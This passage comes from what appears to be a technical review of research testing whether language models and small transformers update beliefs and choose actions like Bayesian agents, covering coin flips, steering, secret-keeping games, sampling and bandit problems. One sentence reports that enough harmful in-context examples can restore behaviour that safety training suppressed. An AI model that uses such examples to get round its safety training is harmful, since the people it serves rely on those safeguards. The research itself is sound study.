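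In another *BayesBench* task, the models saw 50 film ratings from one of four types of user. The larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the user's next rating. A model with correct beliefs about the latent task can therefore still predict badly if it doesn't average over those beliefs properly.

The 2026 studies in this section used open-weight models from about 2024, partly because these tests need exact token probabilities, which, as Gupta and colleagues point out, closed models don't provide. The results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

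### Predicting when behaviour will change

Bayes' rule also makes predictions about the shape of a learning curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that a model gives the correct output after n examples:

$$p(n)=w(n)\,P^+ + \big(1-w(n)\big)\,P^-,\qquad w(n)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\rho^-}{\rho^+}\left(\dfrac{P^-}{P^+}\right)^{Kn}}$$

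Here w(n) is the posterior probability of the right task after n examples, ρ⁺ is its prior probability, and P⁺ is the probability of a correct output under this task. A superscript minus marks the same quantities for the wrong tasks. K measures how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose the right task has a prior of 1%, P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.2 and K is 1. With no examples, the correct output has a probability of 0.21. Each example multiplies the odds of the right task by four, so the probability of the correct output rises to 0.44 after three examples and 0.79 after six. With K = 0.5, the same rise would take twice as many examples.

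For M tasks, the Bayesian formula has 3M + 1 free parameters, while the competing formulas, which don't come from Bayes' rule, have 3M or 4M. Arora and colleagues compared them on five tasks, using small GPT-2-style transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. All four formulas fitted the complete curves about equally well, with typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8%. When the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for the others.

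The extrapolation result is more informative, since several smooth formulas can match a curve they were fitted to. Even so, K lets the formula adjust how much an example counts, which exact Bayesian updating doesn't allow. Arora and colleagues justify K on the grounds that examples differ in how many tokens they contain and how informative they are.

They also report accurate predictions for real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that safety training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples. That would explain why enough harmful examples can bring the behaviour back.

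Some changes in behaviour are much more sudden. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 models on sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. After a short sequence, the models continued with random-looking flips, but after a longer one they switched abruptly to repeating the pattern. When asked directly whether a sequence was random, GPT-3.5 also went rapidly from a confident yes to a confident no.

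Gradual updating can produce abrupt changes like this. Suppose the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of a fair coin over a fixed pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in the pattern's favour, because that flip has a probability of one under the pattern and one half under the fair coin. The pattern's probability is 11% after seven such flips, 50% after ten and 89% after thirteen. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the switch as the model settling on one hypothesis, but this calculation produces a steep curve while averaging over both. They compared the shapes of the curves without fitting a formula to them.

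The same work also found that when GPT-3.5 was asked to simulate a weighted coin, its flips were clearly not independent. Each flip depended on the last few, even though the prompt had stated the coin's bias, and the model avoided long runs of the same side, much as people do. A rule that predicted each flip from the average of the previous five reproduced part of this behaviour.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turned the idea of a sudden switch into a numerical prediction in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 question-and-answer examples that displayed a personality trait, such as narcissism, and measured how often its next answer matched the trait. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. This vector was the average activation for prompts that display the trait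 minus the average for contrasting prompts.

In their account, examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior. The log odds that the model displays the trait are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a, b, γ and α are four fitted numbers. Behaviour should switch where the log odds cross zero. If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, that takes 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces it to 9.

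Across five traits, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Its predictions of the switching point had a correlation of 0.97. The experiments also included Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

These are impressive fits for four parameters, but the equation is also an ordinary logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The fit shows that examples and steering have additive effects on the log odds. Calling the examples evidence and the steering a prior is an interpretation, since a constant push towards certain answers late in the network would give the same equation. The formula also departs from exact Bayesian updating on independent examples, in which α would be zero and each example would add the same amount of evidence. It describes averages over many prompts and works only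 for moderate steering. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Inside open-weight models

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) followed up the wind-tunnel experiments by looking for signs of Bayesian updating in the activations of models trained on ordinary text. The models came from six families, and the smallest had 410 million parameters. Each prompt contained up to eight words with labels, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. The researchers compared the uncertainty of each model's prediction with that of a Bayesian calculation. They also found the direction along which the last layer's activations varied most, and checked whether position along it tracked the Bayesian uncertainty.

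| Model | Average error in uncertainty (bits) | Correlation of main direction with Bayesian uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The errors are large for a question with two possible answers, where uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit. The small wind-tunnel networks had errors in the thousandths of a bit on their own tasks. The correlations are stronger, except in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation there to the model's attention mechanism, which compresses the information it stores about earlier tokens. It is the only model in the table with that mechanism, but it is also the only one with a mixture-of-experts design, so the cause is uncertain.

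One of the controls also has a problem. The researchers shuffled the labels among the words and found that activations largely stopped moving along the main direction, as they expected if shuffling removed the evidence. But under their formula, the Bayesian posterior depends only on the number of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change. The models seem to have responded to whether the labels suited the words, which is sensible but isn't what the Bayesian calculation measures.

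Agarwal and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The correlation between that direction and the model's own uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction improved the accuracy slightly. They conclude that the uncertainty direction reflects the computation but does not perform it.

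There is better causal evidence for the simpler claim that Qwen2.5-7B uses some internal record of the coin flips in its prompt. Chlon and colleagues took pairs of coin-flip prompts with different counts and copied a small part of the model's activations from the first prompt to the second. This moved the prediction for the second prompt 85% to 88% of the way to the prediction for the first, while copying random parts had almost no effect. However, a predictor that simply reports frequencies would need the same record.

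In the flight-recommendation task of October 2026, the user's preferences on four features can combine in up to 625 ways, and each choice of flight rules out some of these combinations, so the task can't be solved by counting. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B could do the task only after fine-tuning, and that training on a Bayesian's answers worked better than training on the user's true choices.

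The Bayes-trained version resembled a Bayesian in its mistakes too. When it was wrong, it gave the Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice only 17%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to its accuracy. Restricting its attention so that it could only pass a running belief from one round to the next reduced accuracy from 84% to 56%. When it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once, accuracy fell to 68%. It apparently relies more on the second method, though neither method alone is enough for full accuracy.

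In the unmodified Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe of the activations identified the ideal recommendation only 37% of the time, barely above the one-in-three chance level. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to express what it already encodes, but this fits poorly with their finding that the unmodified model encoded so little. A linear probe could miss beliefs stored in a more complicated form, and the model might have done better if it had been allowed to reason in writing. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the coin experiments. Models of this size learn from pretraining to track frequencies in a prompt roughly, but this one didn't learn a procedure for inferring a stranger's preferences from five choices.

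## Does a model draw one hypothesis or average over all of them?

Most of the tests so far compare a model's next prediction with the Bayesian one. A single prediction often can't show whether a model averages over its hypotheses or draws one at random and follows it. The difference appears when the model produces several outcomes in a row.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and both biases are equally likely. A Bayesian gives the first flip a 0.5 chance of heads. The table shows three ways to generate two flips.

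| Method | Probability of two heads |
|---|---|
| Sample both flips from the first forecast | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Draw one bias, then flip that coin twice | 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 |
| Sample one flip, update on it, then sample the next | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |

The 0.82 in the last row is an average over the two coins. After one head, the 0.9 coin has a posterior probability of 0.9, so the forecast probability of heads on the next flip is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1.

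The last two methods give the same probability to any sequence, whatever its length, because a sequence's probability is the product of each flip's probability given the earlier flips. A language model generates text by the last method, and a continuation generated this way is called a rollout. After two heads, the 0.9 coin already has a posterior probability of 99%, so in most rollouts the posterior soon concentrates on one coin, with each coin favoured in half of them.

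An ideal predictor averages over the remaining hypotheses in each forward pass. Posterior sampling happens across a rollout, as randomly sampled tokens determine which hypothesis the text follows. If a coin is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads, averaging gives a forecast of 0.5 for the first flip and an expected log loss of 1 bit. A forward pass that drew one of the two biases would forecast 0.9 or 0.1 and have an expected loss of 1.74 bits, so pretraining discourages it.

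### Reading a belief from rollouts

By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence behaves as if it had a hidden parameter. For coin flips, that parameter is the long-run share of ones. An ideal predictor's rollout has the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias was drawn from the posterior. As the rollout gets longer, its share of ones approaches that bias, so the long-run share is a draw from the posterior.

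After 5 ones in 32 flips, each generated one raises the predicted probability of ones in later flips, and each zero lowers it. Early chance differences therefore reinforce themselves, so one rollout might settle at 12% ones and another at 25%. Across many rollouts, the shares they settle at follow a Beta(6,28) distribution.

Aswadi and colleagues used this in July 2026 to recover the beliefs of trained transformers, in a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They give the network a prompt, let it generate a long continuation, calculate the share of ones in the whole sequence, and repeat. The distribution of these shares approximates the network's posterior, or its prior if the prompt is empty. For a network trained on coins of every bias, they recovered close matches to the prior, Beta(1,1), and to the posterior after a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, Beta(6,28). Because the continuations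 are finite, the recovered distribution is slightly too narrow. For an ideal predictor given that prompt, the posterior's standard deviation would be about 12% too small with 100 generated flips and 1.5% too small with 1,000.

The same method works for other tasks with a different summary of the rollout. Aswadi and colleagues used the share of each colour for urns, a least-squares fit for linear regression, and the frequency of each transition for Markov chains. When they trained networks on four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the lists of training tasks. With more tasks, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorising solution towards the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks generalised first and specialised later, as in the earlier experiments.

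Different beliefs can produce the same prediction. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who is split evenly between biases of 0.9 and 0.1 both give the next flip a 0.5 chance of heads. In the urn task, with prompts of 16 draws, comparing posteriors revealed the change from memorising to generalising, but comparing predictions didn't. However, predictive Monte Carlo uses only next-token predictions, and two networks whose predictions agreed after every possible sequence would produce identical rollouts. Differences in belief therefore stay hidden only when researchers compare predictions at a few positions or compare only their averages.

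The method also assumes exchangeability, or a similar condition for Markov chains, which a trained network may not satisfy. On unfamiliar regression prompts, the recovered posterior matched neither reference solution. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network's own posterior was unusual or the method had failed.

They don't know whether the method transfers to large language models, and there are reasons to doubt it. Under the discounted updating rule that fitted several models' coin forecasts, each flip moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the distance to 0 or 1, so a long rollout always ends in all heads or all tails. Predictive Monte Carlo would then attribute to the model a belief that every coin has two identical sides. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) prints a model's list of digits that settles into a repeating cycle of all ten. In the long run each digit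 appears equally often, as with a fair ten-sided die, but each digit determines the next.

### Choosing an action by filling in missing data

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to decisions. It uses a table with a row for each action and a column for each round. Each cell holds the outcome that the action would produce in that round, and the player has seen only the outcomes of the actions they took.

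Their algorithm generates the missing cells one at a time, conditioning each on the real cells and those generated so far. It then averages the rewards in each row and takes the action with the highest average. After seeing the real outcome, it discards the generated cells and starts again.

If the predictor's conditional probabilities are exactly right, the completed table is an exact posterior sample of the true table. This correctness lemma follows from multiplying probabilities, as in the coin example. The algorithm therefore takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, which is Thompson sampling without an explicit hypothesis about payout rates.

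Generating only one reward per action doesn't work. Suppose two slot machines are known to have payout rates of 0.6 and 0.5, so there is nothing left to learn. Generating a long sequence of rewards for each machine would nearly always favour the first, but generating one reward for each, with ties broken at random, would favour the second 45% of the time, however long the game lasted. Cai and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

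The lemma doesn't require exchangeability. With K actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues bound the average loss per round, relative to always taking the best action, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}$$

For three machines and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.04. With an imperfect predictor, the bound also depends on how much the predictor's log loss exceeds the minimum. This version does assume that the real outcomes are exchangeable.

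In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the method to cases where each round comes with new information, such as a reader's profile on a news site. Their algorithm fits a decision rule to the completed table and uses it for one round. They assume that rounds are exchangeable, that past outcomes don't affect the new information, and that the distribution of this information is known. To simplify the modelling, they also treat the outcomes of different actions as independent.

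In both papers, a separate program keeps the table, requests the samples and compares the rows. The results prove that a good enough predictor can support Thompson sampling, but not that a language model does anything similar when someone simply asks it to choose an action.

### Several tasks at once

There is direct evidence that large models average over tasks within a forward pass. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. One prompt contained sums answered in numerals, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B put 98% of its probability on the four correct answers, with 52% on one and 11% to 22% on each of the others. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also gave noticeable probability to at least two tasks in each of four such mixtures.

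Xiong and colleagues then looked at task vectors, the activations that represent the task in the prompt, in the smaller Llama-3 8B. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model assigned probability to both answers, which is causal evidence for averaging. The match was imperfect because the inserted averages produced more irrelevant output than real mixed prompts did.

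Xiong and colleagues connect these results to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, but one of their experiments complicates that connection. They trained a transformer with 86 million parameters on prompts that each contained only one task. When they tested it on a mixture of two tasks, its probabilities roughly followed the proportions in the prompt. A Bayesian who expected one task per prompt would instead strongly favour the more frequent task. Even with a 10% chance of error on each example, 12 examples of one task against 8 of another would give odds of over 6,000 to 1 for the first. The network's averaging would make sense for a Bayesian who expected the task to be chosen afresh for each example, but the network never saw such prompts in training.

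Xiong and colleagues also describe "generation collapse", in which a model converges on one task after producing the first token of its answer. They treat this as a limitation, but an ideal predictor would do the same, because a first token that is a French word rules out the English answer.

### Secrets that nobody chose

If a model makes its choices only by writing tokens, it shouldn't be able to choose something secretly and remember it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options, with instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could hold a secret choice that differed from the others. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options.

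The models reliably used a choice once it was in the text. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, Shkolnikov let the model sample a choice and kept it in the text, and the model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a model that sees only the conversation can't reliably keep a secret word. Suppose two words both fit the conversation so far, and the correct reply to the next guess depends on which is the secret. The model's reply probabilities are the same whichever word is the secret, so it can't be reliably right in both cases. Hidden reasoning can hold the secret, but only if the model writes it there and the system keeps that reasoning between turns.

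A model can still play a convincing game. In Bulls-and-Cows, a player guesses a secret five-digit number, and the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes an ideal host with no secret. For each guess, it draws a random number consistent with all its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and forgets it. The calculation is the same as for the coin, except that the host's answers narrow down the secret over the course of the game. Its games have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host who picked a number at random at the start. In 300 simulated games with each host, players averaged 5.92 guesses against both.

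ChatGPT Voice fell far short of this ideal when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with it in November 2026. It contradicted its earlier answers in every game, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its answers had ruled out every number except 73685, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT said that only two digits were correct. An exact posterior predictive would have given the winning reply a probability of one. Five spoken games in Turkish are a small sample of one product, but no secret number could make the contradictory answers consistent, so each error is a failure to condition on the text.

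### Deterministic answers that look like a prior

Some researchers have assumed that a model's answers are posterior samples and used them to infer its prior. In a method borrowed from psychology, the experimenter tells a model how many of 10 coin flips were heads and asks it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. The experimenter converts the answer into a bias, simulates 10 new flips with that bias, and asks again. If each answer reflects a draw from the posterior, the biases eventually follow the prior, whatever the starting point.

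*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how repeatedly feeding a model flips simulated from its own predictions can produce what looks like a prior belief that coins are completely biased. A model that always repeats the observed proportion will predict 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The next 10 flips are simulated at that rate, so the number of heads varies by chance from round to round. Eventually all 10 land the same way, and the model predicts only that side from then on. Starting from 3 heads, 30% of runs end in all heads and 70% in all tails.

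They test this by changing the starting number. GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the starting number almost exactly as the repeating rule predicts, so its answers were not posterior samples. The starting number had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. In a second task, on life expectancy, the starting age had no effect on any of the models, which all date from 2024.

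Cui and Yu classify models that forget the starting point as stochastic, but the test supports only the opposite conclusion. A model that always answered with the add-one rule would be deterministic, yet its runs would never get stuck at either extreme and would settle into a hump around one half from any starting point. The two Claude models produced humps of roughly this kind. Asking the same question many times and looking at the spread of answers would be a more direct test.

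### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they asked it to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it chose B.

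Error here is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Across five targets, the error was 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one sample per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution.

Describing a distribution that the prompt states may require little more than copying. A better test used 100 survey questions without giving their answer distributions in the prompt. GPT-4o's error was 0.22 when it estimated the distributions directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was good at recognising a coin's bias from data but poor at generating flips with a given bias.

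Much of the error comes from post-training. Jang and colleagues found that instruction training raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the OLMo-2 family, the error grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44 overall. More pretraining on other text didn't have this effect.

These errors would also distort posterior sampling across a rollout. Suppose a model gives the first flip of the 0.9-or-0.1 coin a 0.95 chance of heads instead of 0.5, and then updates perfectly. About 86% of its rollouts will settle on the coin that favours heads, rather than the correct 50%.

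Changing how the decoder samples can't do much about this, because the model's probabilities are already wrong. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. They then trained the model on groups of its own samples, giving an outcome a positive reward if it appeared among the group's other samples less often than the target required, and a negative reward if it appeared more often.

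On kinds of distribution the model hadn't seen in training, this lowered the typical excess error (the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance) from 0.59 to 0.38. For the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model's probability of heads fell to 0.041, still eight times too high.

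## Do transformers choose actions as a posterior sampler would?

Predicting a coin flip doesn't affect what anyone learns about the coin, but a player choosing between slot machines learns only about the machines they play. Researchers call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, and they call each machine an arm. The player has to balance exploring arms they know little about against exploiting the arm that looks best. The usual score is regret, which is the best arm's expected payout minus the chosen arm's, added up over all rounds.

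### Two slot machines

Suppose a player starts with flat priors over the payout rates of two machines, then wins once on the first and loses once on the second. Their beliefs are now Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2), with expected rates of 2/3 and 1/3. A greedy player always picks the first machine. A Thompson sampler draws a rate for each machine and plays the one with the higher draw. The first rate has density 2x, and the second falls below x with probability 1 − (1−x)², so the sampler picks the first machine with probability

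$$\int_0^1 2x\,\big(1-(1-x)^2\big)\,dx=\frac56$$

The other 1/6 protects against bad luck. If the machines pay out 40% and 60% of the time, the worse one will win on its first play and the better one will lose on its first play in 16% of games. A player who always chooses the machine with the higher average payout then never returns to the better one, because its average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. The Thompson sampler eventually returns to it, because its chance of switching would rise towards 36% if it kept playing only the worse machine.

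An agent can also explore without randomness. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each arm's average payout, larger for arms it has played less, and picks the arm with the highest total. Its regret is also low, so low regret alone doesn't show that an agent samples from a posterior.

### Training on histories or on best actions

Algorithm Distillation, which Michael Laskin and others introduced in 2022, is one of two well-known ways to train a transformer to solve such problems in context. Researchers record how a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves over time on many tasks, then train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) shows that an ideally trained transformer imitates the source algorithm, so it will learn badly if the source does.

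Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed the training target in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the best action in a task, which they knew because they had created the task, from a history of actions and rewards in it. The history can come from random play.

In the ideal case, this produces Thompson sampling. Suppose the training tasks are pairs of slot machines with every payout rate equally likely. Among the tasks whose history is a win on the first machine and a loss on the second, the first machine is better in 5/6 of them. The label is therefore "first" 5/6 of the time, and the prediction with the lowest log loss gives "first" a probability of 5/6. In general, for a history D and possible tasks τ, the ideal network's probability for action a is

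$$\pi(a\mid D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is the best action in }\tau]$$

The right-hand side is the total posterior probability of the tasks in which a is best, which is also how often a Thompson sampler picks a.

The network predicts which action is best, so the decoder makes a Thompson sampling choice when it samples an action from those predictions, and the network doesn't have to draw a hypothesis first. If the decoder always took the most probable action instead, it would play the first machine every time.

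### What the theorem assumes

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a network that fits its training distribution exactly, provided that whoever collected the histories had no inside knowledge of the task. If the collector knew which machine was better and mostly played that one, the number of plays would itself be evidence of which machine was better. When they trained a second network on histories with many expert choices, it behaved more like a cautious method that avoids machines with little data.

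For tasks with several steps, the theorem covers a version of DPT that also receives the actions it has taken in the current attempt. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor. A posterior sampler picks an end and walks all the way there. A network given only its position and its earlier attempts would give left and right equal probability at every step, and would wander around the middle. With the current attempt's actions as input, its first step sets the direction of the later ones, much as early flips influence later ones in a rollout. The DPT that Lee and colleagues tested on navigation tasks does not receive these actions, so it only approximates posterior sampling there.

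Lin and colleagues replace the assumption of a perfect fit with a bound. Leaving out terms for the network's size and its approximation error, the difference in total reward between the trained network and Thompson sampling is at most proportional to

$$T^2\sqrt{R/n}$$

where T is the number of rounds, n is the number of training histories, and R measures how differently the data collector and a Thompson sampler behave. R can be enormous. If the collector chose at random among five arms and the Thompson sampler had settled on one, every further round would multiply R by almost 5. After a hundred such rounds the bound would guarantee nothing. Lin and colleagues also prove that some transformer can closely approximate Thompson sampling when rewards depend linearly on known features of the arms, but not that training will find it.

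In practice, DPT did better than this bound suggests. Lee and colleagues trained it on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards, and its regret over 500 rounds matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In another experiment, the arms' rewards depended linearly on hidden features. The training histories came from a Thompson sampler that did not use this structure, yet DPT had far lower regret than that sampler and came close to a specialised method that was given the features. Imitation of the sampler would not explain this improvement, but a posterior over the training tasks does, because in those tasks evidence about one arm is also evidence about the others.

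### Two tests of the trained networks

Because different rules can have similar regret, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) examined action probabilities directly. It counts a transformer as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule for turning a hypothesis into an action reproduce the transformer's probabilities. This criterion concerns only outputs and, like the earlier martingale tests on coin flips, allows any prior.

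A posterior sampler has to meet two conditions, the first of which is sufficient-statistic invariance. When the noise level is known, the posterior for a slot machine depends only on how many times it has been played and how much it has paid out in total. Payouts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 should therefore have the same effect as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, in any order. Chen and colleagues changed the histories in two ways that preserve both numbers. They sorted the rounds from lowest to highest reward, and replaced each machine's rewards with their average plus random noise that sums to zero.

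The second condition is the martingale property, applied here to action probabilities. If the network extends the history with its own predicted actions and rewards, those probabilities should not change on average. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do.

| Network | Training target | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | Best action | All failed | Not applicable |
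| DPT′ | Best action and its reward | All failed | All failed |
| GDPT | Next action and reward in a Thompson sampler's history | All failed | 78 of 80 failed |

The networks were small, with four layers and 32 numbers per position. The experiments covered bandits with bell-curve rewards, win-or-lose rewards, and rewards that depend linearly on known features, and each test used 5,000 samples. GDPT's two exceptions were both on win-or-lose bandits, starting from histories that the network had collected itself. One had a history of 50 rounds and a continuation of 100 (p = 0.099), and the other had a history of 100 rounds and a continuation of 400 (p = 0.094).

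Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of these failures, although it explains much of the non-Bayesian behaviour of language models on coin flips. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not matter, by removing the position encoding, letting every position attend to every other, and averaging the results. Sorting then had no effect, but both networks still failed the replacement test, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

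That conclusion depends on the two tests that are easiest to question. The replacement noise was uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation was about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the rewards in training. The altered histories therefore varied more than almost any the network had seen. Sorted histories are just as unnatural, since rewards almost never rise steadily for 500 rounds. Exact posterior sampling should pass both tests, but a network could match it closely on ordinary histories and still fail on such rare ones.

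The martingale test has a different problem with DPT′, which learns to predict the reward of the best arm. In the example with two machines, the better machine, whichever it is, has an expected payout rate of 0.70. The first machine's expected rate is 0.67 and the second's is 0.33. If DPT′ picks the second machine and then generates a reward suited to the best one, the reward will usually be too high, so even an ideal DPT′ could fail the test.

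GDPT is the clearer case because it learns to predict the reward of whichever arm comes next in the history. It failed nearly all of its martingale tests, but each test used only one starting history, so the 80 results cover a narrower range of situations than you might expect from so many.

### How far off were they?

Many of the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true average difference were zero. It gets smaller as the difference grows, but also as the number of samples grows, so it doesn't measure how wrong the network is.

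The test statistic shows how the two effects combine. If z̄ is the average change in the action probabilities, S is the covariance of the changes and N is the number of samples, then

$$T^2 = N\,\bar z^{\top}S^{-1}\bar z$$

Dividing by N and taking the square root gives the size of the average change, in standard deviations. The table shows conversions of some of the reported p-values for five arms and 5,000 samples.

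| p-value | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (the threshold) | 0.04 |
| 0.013 (GDPT, win-or-lose bandit, 50 rounds then 450 more) | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻¹¹² (DPT, sorted history of 50 rounds) | 0.32 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.53 |

Some of the failures are therefore barely detectable, and others are moderate. Even half a standard deviation may be a small change in probability, because the standard deviation measures the spread of the changes themselves. If it were 0.01, half of it would be 0.005. Larger errors in opposite directions on different histories can also cancel out in an average.

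The networks could fail these tests and still choose well partly because small differences in action probabilities can have little effect on the expected payout. In the example with two machines, picking the first machine 80% of the time instead of 83% changes the expected payout by only about 0.01 per round. On bandits with bell-curve rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities differed measurably.

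The evidence supports calling these networks approximate posterior samplers on the kinds of bandit they were trained on. It rules out exact posterior sampling, which is unsurprising for a four-layer network trained on finite data. It does not show whether the networks represent a posterior internally.

### Early language models at the slot machines

DPT learns from millions of examples of the right action, whereas a language model trained on text has to choose an action from a description of the game and the results so far.

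In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 often settled on one button early. In five of its ten 100-round games, it never pressed the best button after round 50. A greedy algorithm did the same in 48% of games and Thompson sampling in 1%. When the experimenters instead asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and drew the choice themselves, the choices stayed spread almost evenly across the buttons.

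Only GPT-4 succeeded on this task, and only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, a table of each button's plays and average reward, and repeated instructions to reason step by step. With that prompt, it went the whole second half without pressing the best button in only 3% of 40 longer games. The figure was 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the table.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues thought that the successful version behaved most like Thompson sampling, but it can't literally have been sampling, because they ran it at temperature 0. Raising the temperature evens out the token probabilities, and at 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token. GPT-4's exploration must have come from its written reasoning about the table. Its behaviour therefore resembled posterior sampling but lacked the random draw that defines it.

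### Exploring and exploiting separately

Some of these failures had little to do with exploration. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) showed models a complete record of rewards for five arms and asked them to pick the one with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long, while GPT-5-mini was always right. An agent that misjudges the averages will look like a poor explorer even if it has a sensible rule for exploring.

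Newer models still had trouble when the best arm depended on other information. In one version, two numbers on a screen determined each arm's expected payout. Models in the GPT-5 family generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat a simple linear regression. That comparison favours regression because the payouts were linear, but regression also beat the models on a text-based task where they weren't.

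Harris and Slivkins found the models more useful for suggesting what to try. When the possible actions were thousands of films or paper titles, a model could propose a short list of promising ones for a standard bandit algorithm to test. This relies more on knowledge from pretraining than on anything the model learns during the game. In Bayesian terms, the model supplies a good prior and the bandit algorithm does the updating.

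### Greedy choices and copied ones

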